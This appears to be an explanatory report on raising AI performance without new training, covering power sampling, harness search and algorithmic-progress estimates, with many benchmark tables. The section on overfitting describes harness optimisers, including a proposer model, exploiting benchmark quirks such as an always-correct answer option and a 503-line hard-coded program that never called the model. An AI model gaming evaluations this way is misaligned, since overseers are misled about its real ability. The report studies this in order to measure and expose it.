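Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, since that would require adding up the powered probabilities of every possible answer. Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
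2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm accepts the new version $x'$ in place of the old version $x$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q$ is the probability of proposing one version from the other.

4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model adds another block and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

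Without the $q$ terms, versions that the model proposes often would get too much weight. If two versions are equally easy to propose and the new one is half as likely, the algorithm accepts it one time in 16. Occasionally accepting a less likely version helps the sampler escape a plausible but mistaken line of reasoning.

For comparison, Karan and Du trained each model with GRPO on the MATH training problems. The table gives single-answer accuracy. MATH500 contains the same kind of problems as the training set, while HumanEval tests programming and GPQA Diamond tests science.

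| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

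On MATH500, power sampling recovered 86 or 87% of the gain from GRPO without training, a checker or any examples. On HumanEval it did better than GRPO, though GRPO had trained only on mathematics. Power sampling also kept the variety that RL tends to remove. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it beat GRPO when given more than one attempt per problem, and it matched the base model with many attempts (high $k$).

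This is the strongest evidence that, in this setting, most of what RL added was already available in the base model. Surprisingly, lowering the temperature alone, which requires no extra computation, recovered two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500 for the mathematics model and just over half for the general one. Much of the measured gap between an RL model and a base model sampled at temperature 1 therefore comes from sharpening the output distribution.

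These results also call for caution. Both models in the table are from the Qwen2.5 family, and *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that even training with random rewards could raise such models' mathematics scores. The two models also have identical scores with ordinary sampling on HumanEval and on GPQA, which may be a copying error. Karan and Du's third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was already instruction-tuned, and GRPO lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling's lead of almost 60 points over GRPO on that test is therefore better evidence of a failed training run than of the benefits of sampling.

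Frontier laboratories also do much more than run GRPO on one set of mathematics problems. The answers averaged only 679 tokens, and the number of tokens power sampling generates grows quickly with answer length. With $N$ rounds per block, block size $B$ and answer length $T$, it generates about $NT/4B$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. That multiple was 8.84 for these answers, and would be about 390 for a 30,000-token chain of reasoning at the same settings. Adding rounds doesn't help much, since accuracy levelled off after about ten.

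### Faster samplers in 2026

Several groups have since tried to reduce the computation required. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) proved that the power distribution's probability for the next token is the low-temperature probability multiplied by a correction for what comes later, then rescaled. In the example with A and B, the correction is 1 for A because it has only one possible continuation. It is 1/3 for B because each of its three continuations has a conditional probability of 1/3. Multiplying B's 0.36 by 1/3 gives 0.12, the same weight as squaring the probabilities of B's whole answers and adding them. Their algorithm estimates the correction by sampling a few continuations for each leading candidate token. They report that it is over ten times faster than Karan and Du's method and matches or beats GRPO in several settings.

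In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the Metropolis-Hastings approach but stopped choosing at random where to start rewriting an answer. Most tokens in an answer are nearly certain, so rewriting from them wastes computation. Their sampler concentrates on positions where the model's next-token distribution is spread out, such as the choice of a method.

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found an error in the earlier sampler. Once it accepted a shorter answer, it could never return to a longer one, so it did not sample from the intended distribution even after many rounds. Karan and Du's scores remain valid for the algorithm they ran. The new method fixes the error and runs several copies of the sampler at different values of $\alpha$. Copies with a low $\alpha$ explore more widely. When one finds an answer to which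 the model assigns a higher probability than the answer held by the copy at the next higher $\alpha$, the two copies swap answers.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues report that this sampling method brought Qwen3.5-9B to or above the level of frontier models on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2024 and 2025, and LiveCodeBench v5. Qwen's developers normally use such names for post-trained models and add "Base" to the names of base models, so the result may show that sampling adds to post-training rather than replacing it. The same result from a base model would be remarkable. The frontier scores also came from others' reports, not from tests run with the same set-up.

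### How much training the extra computation replaces

Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods ranging from tools to better fine-tuning data in 2023. Most of the methods improved a benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. When a method needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

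A method can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute would, but also use a lot of compute for each answer. The table takes three of their cases and adds a rough calculation in the last column, which assumes that compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters.

| Method | Smaller model with the method, and the larger model it matched or beat | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra computation per answer | Cost relative to a plain answer from the larger model |
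|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | PaLM 62B, PaLM 540B | about 9 | up to 10 times | about the same |
| Picking from 100 solutions with a trained verifier | GPT-3 6B, GPT-3 175B | over 26 | 200 times | 7 times |
| A million samples instead of a thousand | AlphaCode 300M, AlphaCode 9B | over 100 | 1,000 times | 33 times |

In the second row, the extra computation goes into writing 100 solutions to a school mathematics problem and rating each one. Using the small model avoids a training run 26 times larger, but each answer takes about seven times as much computation as one from the big model. The small model is therefore a good choice for someone with a few hard questions, but a poor one for a company with millions of users.

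Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from results in other people's papers rather than running their own experiments. Their estimate for chain of thought was inflated because PaLM 540B had too little training for its size, and the gain was much smaller when they repeated the estimate with data from newer models. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well. Some estimates are not believable. A simple extrapolation put the gain from better mathematics data plus majority voting at a factor of 1,200,000 on one benchmark, mostly because extra pretraining barely improved scores there. The survey is good evidence that cheap methods could produce large gains in 2023, but its individual multipliers don't apply to models that already reason at length by default.

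### Land's system for ARC-AGI-2

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system, built by one person outside the laboratories, that scored 72.9% on the non-public test tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The score was the highest verified result when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, announced it on 3 February 2026.

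The system produces up to 29 candidate solutions to each puzzle. Some come from models given the grids as text, some from models given them as images, and some from programs the models write. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system stops there. Otherwise it gives all the candidates, with their reasoning, to three copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Each copy picks the two most convincing solutions, and a points system determines the two final guesses the benchmark allows.

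Land also ran the system on public tasks and published the details, which make it possible to see where the score came from. Those tasks contain 167 test grids:

| Outcome on the public tasks | Grids |
|---|---|
| At least one candidate was correct | 144 |
| The system's final guesses included the correct grid | 128 |
| The two most common candidates included the correct grid | 120 |

So simple voting over the candidates would have achieved most of the result. The judges recovered seven correct answers that voting would have missed, and one more by combining parts of several wrong candidates. In one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges still included the only correct candidate in their guesses. However, they failed 17 times to choose a correct answer that was among the candidates. In one puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downwards but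 the test added walls, and the judges rejected the few candidates that accounted for the walls.

The system relied heavily on the frontier models it called. GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 candidates and all the judgements, Google's Gemini 3 produced seven candidates, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced one. On its own, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task. Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher but cost $38.99 per task, about 20 times as much. Failed calls to OpenAI's servers probably inflated that figure, since the public run cost $19.69 per task. Land didn't test the same design with weaker models, so how much it would improve them is unknown. The gain is independent of frontier training in that he changed no weights, but the system still relied on models that frontier training had produced.

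Land also lost the lead within days, when an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, up from 45.1% for the preview version. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's model uses extra computation for reasoning. Land had expected better models to narrow the gap between his system and a single model, and argued that the design mattered more than the score.

Land observed that asking a model for hints and feeding them into a second attempt made the candidates more alike and lowered performance, as did giving detailed instructions about how to reason. He thinks hard puzzles need unusual ideas, which both methods discourage. Each full run cost about $2,400, so he couldn't afford controlled comparisons, and these remain observations from development.

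### When extra computation stops helping

The gain from selecting among samples depends on how reliably the judge identifies correct answers. In the earlier example, the model answers correctly 10% of the time and gives a polished wrong answer 30% of the time. Best-of-16 with a perfect checker returns a correct answer 81% of the time. If a reward model scores the polished answer highest, best-of-16 returns that wrong answer 99.7% of the time, and drawing more samples makes this error even more likely.

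Even a good checker can fail on hard problems. Suppose it passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 84% of the answers that pass are correct, but if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, only 9% are. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but doesn't raise the share of passing answers that are correct. This is why large-scale sampling works best for programs that have thorough tests and for proofs that a computer can verify.

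Returns also diminish with a perfect checker. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, the first 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. The next 20 add 23 percentage points and the 20 after that add 8, though each batch uses the same amount of computation.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the large model's output distribution, which allows more attempts in the same time. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the draft model gave a token probability $q$ and the large model gives it probability $p$, the system keeps the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens for which $p$ exceeds $q$, in proportion to $p - q$.

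Suppose the large model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The system keeps a drafted A three times out of four, so A appears 60% of the time. It keeps every drafted B (20%) and replaces every rejected A with B (another 20%), so B appears 40% of the time. The output has exactly the large model's distribution, so speculative decoding adds no ability and can change a benchmark score only by chance.

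If the draft model proposes four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of passing, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. This saves time because a large model generating a single answer spends much of each pass moving its weights through memory, so checking several tokens takes little longer than producing one. The saving is smaller when the hardware is working on many answers at once, as it often is in best-of-n. Sequential methods, such as revision and long chains of reasoning, stand to gain more.

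Long reasoning is the most widely used of these methods, and it depends on training more than the others do. GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its "high" reasoning setting and 52.9% at "x-high", for only 51 cents more per task. Only the setting differs, so the gain comes from inference-time compute. But a base model told to write 30,000 tokens about a puzzle would probably drift or repeat itself long before the end. Models such as DeepSeek R1 learned to use long reasoning in large RLVR stages. Raising the reasoning setting requires no new training, but the extra tokens help largely because the developer has already done that training.

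## Gains from changing the software around an unchanged model

Extra computation lets a model make more attempts or reason for longer, but mostly about the same information. A new harness can change both the information the model receives and the tools it can use.

The choice of harness can change scores a lot. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The model scored between 58.0% and 81.8% across nine harnesses, although Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the highest score from the public code.

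### How automated harness search works

Engineers usually improve a harness by reading failed runs and adjusting the code. Lee and colleagues gave this job to a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, which they call the proposer. The model that solves the tasks keeps the same weights throughout. The search repeats three steps:

1. The proposer looks through a folder that holds the code, scores and execution traces of every harness tried so far. A trace records the prompts, answers, tool calls and errors from a run.
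2. It works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes new ones, each a single Python program.
3. The system runs the new harnesses on a set of search tasks and saves the results in the folder.

A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The traces matter most. On text classification, the best harness scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the proposer could read traces, but 41.3% when it had only code and scores. Adding written summaries to the code and scores didn't help (38.7%).

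On new examples, the classification harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. In mathematics, the search produced a method for retrieving solved problems similar to the one at hand. This method raised average accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems from 34.1% to 38.8% across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Ordinary keyword retrieval from the same collection raised accuracy by 3.4 points, so the method found by the search added only 1.3 points more.

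The Terminal-Bench 2 result is even weaker. Lee and colleagues searched for a better harness and tested it on the same 89 tasks. With Opus 4.6, the new harness beat the better of the two starting harnesses by 1.7 percentage points, or about one and a half tasks.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searches over prompts alone. Its optimiser keeps a pool of prompts and revises one that does best on at least one task, so a prompt that handles a few unusual tasks can still be chosen despite a low average score. A language model reads the traces and error messages from a small batch of tasks and rewrites the prompt, and the new version joins the pool if it does better on that batch. In one question-answering system, the starting prompt contained only an instruction to write a search query from the question and a summary of the first results. The optimised prompt included instructions for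 finding missing information, for instance by looking up the population of a whole region when the first search had found only that of one parish.

Across six tasks, GEPA, which rewrites a model's instructions instead of changing its weights, outperformed reinforcement learning with GRPO by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer runs. However, the GRPO baseline had 24,000 runs, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands, so longer training might have closed the performance gap.

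### Gains on tasks outside the search

In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used separate groups of tasks to search for harnesses, choose among them and run the final test. On SWE-Bench Pro, they searched using tasks from one software project, chose using two others and tested on three more. GAIA2 tests an assistant on a simulated smartphone. Opus 4.6 both solved the tasks and revised the harnesses. The table gives single-attempt scores.

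| Test | Original harness | GEPA | Meta-Harness | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2, 300 tasks | 53.0% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 62.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 237 tasks | 37.3% | 42.5% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, 40 tasks | 40.0% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |

The paper's abstract correctly gives the SWE-Bench Pro gain as 9.6 points, the difference between scores of 37.3% and 46.9%. Averaging the scores for the three test projects, weighted by number of tasks, reproduces both figures, so the 8.4-point gain given in the results section is a misprint.

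The averages don't show how much the gains vary. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose by 17.4 points on Ansible but only 2.4 on Element-web. Ansible is written in Python, like the project used for the search, which may explain some of the difference. On Terminal-Bench 2, ten points is four tasks, and a harness that experts tuned by hand came within one task of AutoSaddler's score. When Park and colleagues repeated the GAIA2 search, the new harness scored 58.6%, a gain of 5.6 points, down from 9.0 in the first search.

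AutoSaddler's advantage came partly from rejecting bad changes. Without the separate selection tasks and a step that reviewed each change's side effects, the final harness scored 50.6% on GAIA2, lower than the original harness. In that version, the optimiser had added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the model to use it instead of the normal one. The share of previously solved development tasks that now failed rose from 8% to 22%.

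In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better harness could let a small model replace an expensive one. They used seven routine business tasks, such as auditing attendance records and writing tests for websites, and three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the expensive model, and it also revised the small models' harnesses on a budget of $20 per search.

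The best small model, Gemma 4 26B, averaged 31.4% with a generic harness and 80.2% with optimised ones. Gemini averaged 89.7% but cost about 25 times as much per task. Of the 21 combinations of task and small model, 16 improved significantly and seven closed the gap with Gemini.

Some of the changes were simple. On a task of approving equipment budgets, the new harness gave Gemma a fixed plan and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message twice. Its score rose from 75.0% to 98.3%. On a task of finding anomalies in sensor data, its score rose from 5.0% to 99.4% after the optimiser cut more than 40 tools to seven, added a simpler way to query the database, and told the model how the tables were named. Gemma could evidently do most of this work already, and had scored 5.0% mainly because it had trouble with the tools and lacked information about the database.

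A harness couldn't make up for every weakness. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, rose from 9.5% to only 25.0% on average, and stayed at zero on two tasks. Yang and colleagues also varied the number of different workflows in two of the tasks, and average scores with optimised harnesses fell from 89.1% for the most uniform sets to 68.0% for the most varied. Gemini was tested only with the generic harness, so the comparison shows what a company could save by adapting a small model, not how close the two models would be if both had adapted harnesses.

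### More reliable success or newly solvable tasks

To test whether a new harness makes new tasks solvable, Kim and colleagues ran the Meta-Harness search with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer, then gave each model up to 64 or 128 attempts per task with the old and new harnesses. They also tested the old harness with either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning.

In each of the first three tests, the model received a fixed input and gave one answer. It had to diagnose a condition from a description of symptoms, name the criminal charges in a case (LawBench), or identify the chemicals that would react to form a given product (USPTO). The tests used OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters.

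| Test | Attempts | 20B, old harness | 20B, optimised harness | 120B, old harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Diagnosis | 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench | 64 | 53.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO | 64 | 28.0% | 32.0% | 35.0% |

On LawBench, the 20B model with the optimised harness led the 120B model by 16.05 points with one attempt. The lead disappeared by 11 attempts, and at 64 the 20B model trailed by 4 points. Most of the 20B model's gain was elicitation, since 21.02 of the 25.14 points it gained with one attempt came from 49 cases that it had already solved at least once with the old harness.

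But seven LawBench cases that the model had never solved in 64 attempts contributed 4.64 points, an average success rate of about 66% on those cases. That rise is far too large to be luck. On USPTO, seven newly solved problems contributed only 0.19 points, an average success rate of about 3%, so the old harness might have solved some of them with another 64 attempts.

The comparison at 64 attempts may be somewhat unfair to the optimised harness. Kim and colleagues ran these tests at temperature 0, so differences between attempts had to come mostly from the prompts. The old harness drew a fresh set of examples for every attempt. The optimised harness retrieved information relevant to each case, so its prompts probably varied less between attempts. Less variety would lower its score at 64 attempts, as in Munjal and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models.

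Changing the harness can help more when the model can search for information or act on its surroundings. HotpotQA questions require facts from two documents. One question required information about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness repeated the original question as its second search query, never retrieved the text about Litto in 128 runs, and reported that the documents did not mention the producer. The optimised harness searched for Litto's name once it had found it. It retrieved the text in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122.

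This is clear expansion at 128 attempts under Kim and colleagues' definition. The model and harness together could solve a wider range of questions, but the model's reading and reasoning hadn't improved. It could answer the question as soon as it had the right text.

Overall, the optimised harnesses raised the performance of the models that were smaller or reasoned less close to that of the stronger models on HotpotQA and on AppWorld, where a model writes code to operate simulated phone and web applications. The pattern was different on the hard tasks. This table gives the share of them solved within 128 attempts.

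| Hard tasks | Old harness | Optimised harnesses | Stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 8B | 70.7% | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.0% (Qwen3 32B) |
| AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort | 82.5% | 88.9% to 92.1% | 92.1% (high effort) |

No selected harness beat the stronger alternative on the hard tasks at any number of attempts. On AppWorld, though, the optimised harnesses solved more hard tasks than the old one. This is expansion, even if extra reasoning could achieve as much. The percentages correspond to four to six more tasks out of 63.

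On HotpotQA, the gains amount to at most one more question out of 41. All 40 harnesses from one search scored below the 32B model on these questions. Kim and colleagues then ran a search focused on hard questions, which raised single-attempt accuracy from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model. The share of questions solved within 128 attempts didn't change, which fits the view that the harness elicits ability the model already has. But the larger model's final lead is only two questions, so the evidence that a harness can't replace a larger model here is fairly weak.

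The text-classification harness also transferred badly. On three new sets of labels, its solve rate within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the old harness's. The cause was in its code, which used a prompt that allowed several answers at once whenever a task had at least 30 fairly short labels. This suited LawBench, where a case can involve several charges, but the model sometimes gave two labels to bank customers' questions that each needed exactly one.

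### Overfitting and the cost of extra attempts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, set out to measure how much of a harness gain comes from rules like that. They compare four scores on the search tasks. $S(H_0)$ is the score with the original harness and $S(\hat{H})$ the score with the optimised one. $S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$ is the original harness's score when it gets as much computation per task as the optimised one, for example through repeated attempts and a vote. $S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})$ is the optimised harness's score after an AI agent, checked by a person, has removed any rules that exploit quirks of the benchmark. The gain then splits into three parts:

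$$\underbrace{S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computation}} + \underbrace{S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Suppose the original harness scores 40% and the optimised one 70%. If the optimised harness drops to 55% without its shortcuts, and the original reaches 50% with extra attempts, then overfitting accounts for 15 of the 30 points and extra computation for 10. Real improvement accounts for at most the other 5, because the audit may miss some shortcuts.

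Ding and colleagues applied the method to three optimisers, including Meta-Harness, and 11 models. They found a statistically significant gain on the search tasks in 21 of 25 settings. In those 21, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Averaging their results separately for each benchmark gives a more useful picture:

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
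|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied ideas) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% depends mostly on the choice of benchmarks. In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option stating that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was always the right answer, and all three optimisers found the pattern. With the Meta-Harness program, a model with 0.8 billion parameters got all 53 test questions of this type right, but only 22 of the other 71.

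In ALFWorld, the same small model's score on the search tasks rose from 0% to 100% with a harness that never called the model, so the perfect score is no evidence about what the model can do. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, had written a 503-line program that listed where household objects are usually found and followed fixed recipes for heating, cooling or cleaning them. Some of the programs also did almost perfectly on held-out games, including kinds of task that Ding and colleagues had kept out of the search. Held-out tests, which normally expose overfitting, can't do so when the same rules solve the whole benchmark.

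The software results look much better, but ruling out overfitting and extra computation doesn't prove that a harness improved. In two of the five SWE-bench settings, Ding and colleagues found neither overfitting nor a benefit from extra computation, yet the optimised harness did worse than the original on new tasks. Outside ALFWorld, the gain on new tasks was smaller than the gain on the search tasks in 13 of 15 settings, and less than half as large in eight. Choosing harnesses with a separate validation set helped in ten of the 16 Meta-Harness settings and hurt in six.

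On CREATE, giving the original harness as much computation as the optimised one accounted for about half of Claude Haiku 4.5's gain, and for one Qwen model it beat the optimised harness. Ding and colleagues also cite *Rethinking the evaluation of harness evolution for agents* (2026), which found that harness search didn't reliably beat parallel attempts or repeated revision when all the methods had the same budget. A developer who wants a better score on a fixed set of tasks should therefore start with simple retries. A reusable harness makes more sense when many similar tasks will follow, because the search is done only once. Yang and colleagues calculate that theirs made up for the resources spent on the search after an average of 13 runs.

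### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model has to discover by playing. The model's score depends partly on how few actions it needs.

Astra's best score at any reasoning setting was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. With both harnesses at the maximum reasoning setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning effort set to "none", they were 35.2% and 96.7%. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less, because the model could reuse earlier work.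 On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

The standard score therefore greatly understates what Astra can do when it keeps its own reasoning. It is still useful for comparing different companies' models, because ARC Prize gives them all the same simple interface. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a misleading comparison that spread after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

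In a fair comparison, the increase between models is still eightfold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the harness change had a large effect on Sol too. Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% required no new training, but the Provider Adapter relies on context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The result doesn't show that a similar harness would help a model trained without those features as much.

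### How far harness gains depend on frontier models

Like Land's system for ARC-AGI-2, most of these experiments left the weights unchanged but still relied on frontier models. These models wrote the harnesses in Meta-Harness, AutoSaddler, and the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. Frontier models also solved the tasks in AutoSaddler and the ARC-AGI-3 tests.

The quality of the proposer seems to matter. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only after coding agents improved greatly around early 2026. When Yang and colleagues switched to a cheaper Gemini model as the proposer, they could afford more rounds but ended up with worse harnesses. A small model can run the finished harness without further help, but some of its gain comes from knowledge and planning that the larger model wrote down for it. In the extreme case of the ALFWorld programs, the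 larger model's rules handled the whole task.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) is a partial exception. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model to edit its own harness without an outside proposer, and reports results comparable to those of Meta-Harness on text classification. This removes the frontier model from the search but requires training the small model, so its weights are not fixed.

Changing both the weights and the harness can also achieve more than changing the harness alone. In *CoTrace* (2026), frontier models revised the harness of Qwen3.5 9B, and the model went from solving 77 of 102 command-line tasks to solving 81. Repeated tests of the same system varied by around two tasks, so this gain is modest. Alternating harness changes with reinforcement learning raised the total from 78 to 90. Five of the 12 extra tasks came from the harness changes and seven from training. The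 trained model did better with the harness used in its training, but its performance got worse with harnesses that didn't match.

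## Gains from architecture and training algorithms

A new harness improves an existing model, but a change to the architecture or training algorithm usually requires a new one. Weights trained in one architecture generally don't work in another, and a better training algorithm only helps models trained with it. A change can therefore need a new pretraining run even if it doesn't depend on post-training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, attribute over 95% of DeepSeek-V3's training cost to pretraining, so an improvement found cheaply in small models is still expensive to use at the frontier.

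One exception is FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one of the main steps in a modern language model. It gives mathematically the same result as the ordinary method, so developers can use it with existing weights. It makes a model cheaper to run but, for the same reason, doesn't improve its answers.

### Many small gains

In 2024, Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of language modelling performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

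They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Nearly all current language models use this architecture, which relates each token directly to all the earlier ones. To see how much each component contributed, the researchers replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retuned the learning rate, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token in unseen text, so lower is better.

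| Modern choice and what it replaced | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser, not plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encodings, not sinusoidal ones | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function, not GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

The gains also don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back at once, they measured a combined difference of only 1.33 times, compared with the 3.55 times predicted from the individual results. Modern components may work best together, so replacing one alone may do more damage than its real contribution would suggest. The size of this effect is uncertain because the same comparison gives 2.7 times when they use individual training curves instead of fitted ones.

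They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. At this small scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. Including generous published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models (in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks) brought the total gain to a factor of about 76. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

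### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues think the missing factor comes from scale. Scale-invariant improvements save the same proportion of compute at any size of training run, while scale-dependent improvements save a larger proportion as the run grows. Experiments on tiny models therefore understate how much compute a scale-dependent improvement saves in a large run.

To test this, they trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best loss $L$ that each design reached with compute $C$. They measured $C$ in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). For the LSTM and for a Transformer with components from around 2017, the fits are

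$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\, C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + 74.9\, C^{-0.089}$$

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. For the modern Transformer it was 0.093, close to the older Transformer's 0.089, so the component changes since 2017 look nearly scale-invariant. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which an LSTM's compute must exceed that of a Transformer trained with compute $C$:

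$$G(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{74.9}\right)^{1/0.067} C^{\,0.089/0.067 - 1} \approx 0.00008 \times C^{0.33}$$

The table applies these formulas to four budgets. Because the published coefficients are rounded, the results are approximate.

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.72 | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.77 | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 3.14 | 280 |
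| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.73 | 1,300 |

Suppose a small developer has 10¹⁸ FLOP and a large one has 10²², and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The small developer's Transformer matches an LSTM trained with 62 times as much compute, while the large developer's matches one trained with 1,300 times as much. Measured in LSTM compute, the large developer's lead grows from a factor of 10,000 to about 200,000. If both had instead adopted a scale-invariant improvement worth a factor of 2, the lead would have stayed at 10,000. This is why Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones.

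Measured by loss, however, the small developer gains more. Its loss falls by 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the large developer, so the gap between their models narrows slightly. The large developer's compute-equivalent gain is so big partly because the LSTM improves slowly at that scale, so matching even a modest reduction in loss would take an enormous amount of extra compute. These fits can't show whether the large developer gains more useful ability, because that depends on how much each further reduction in loss is worth.

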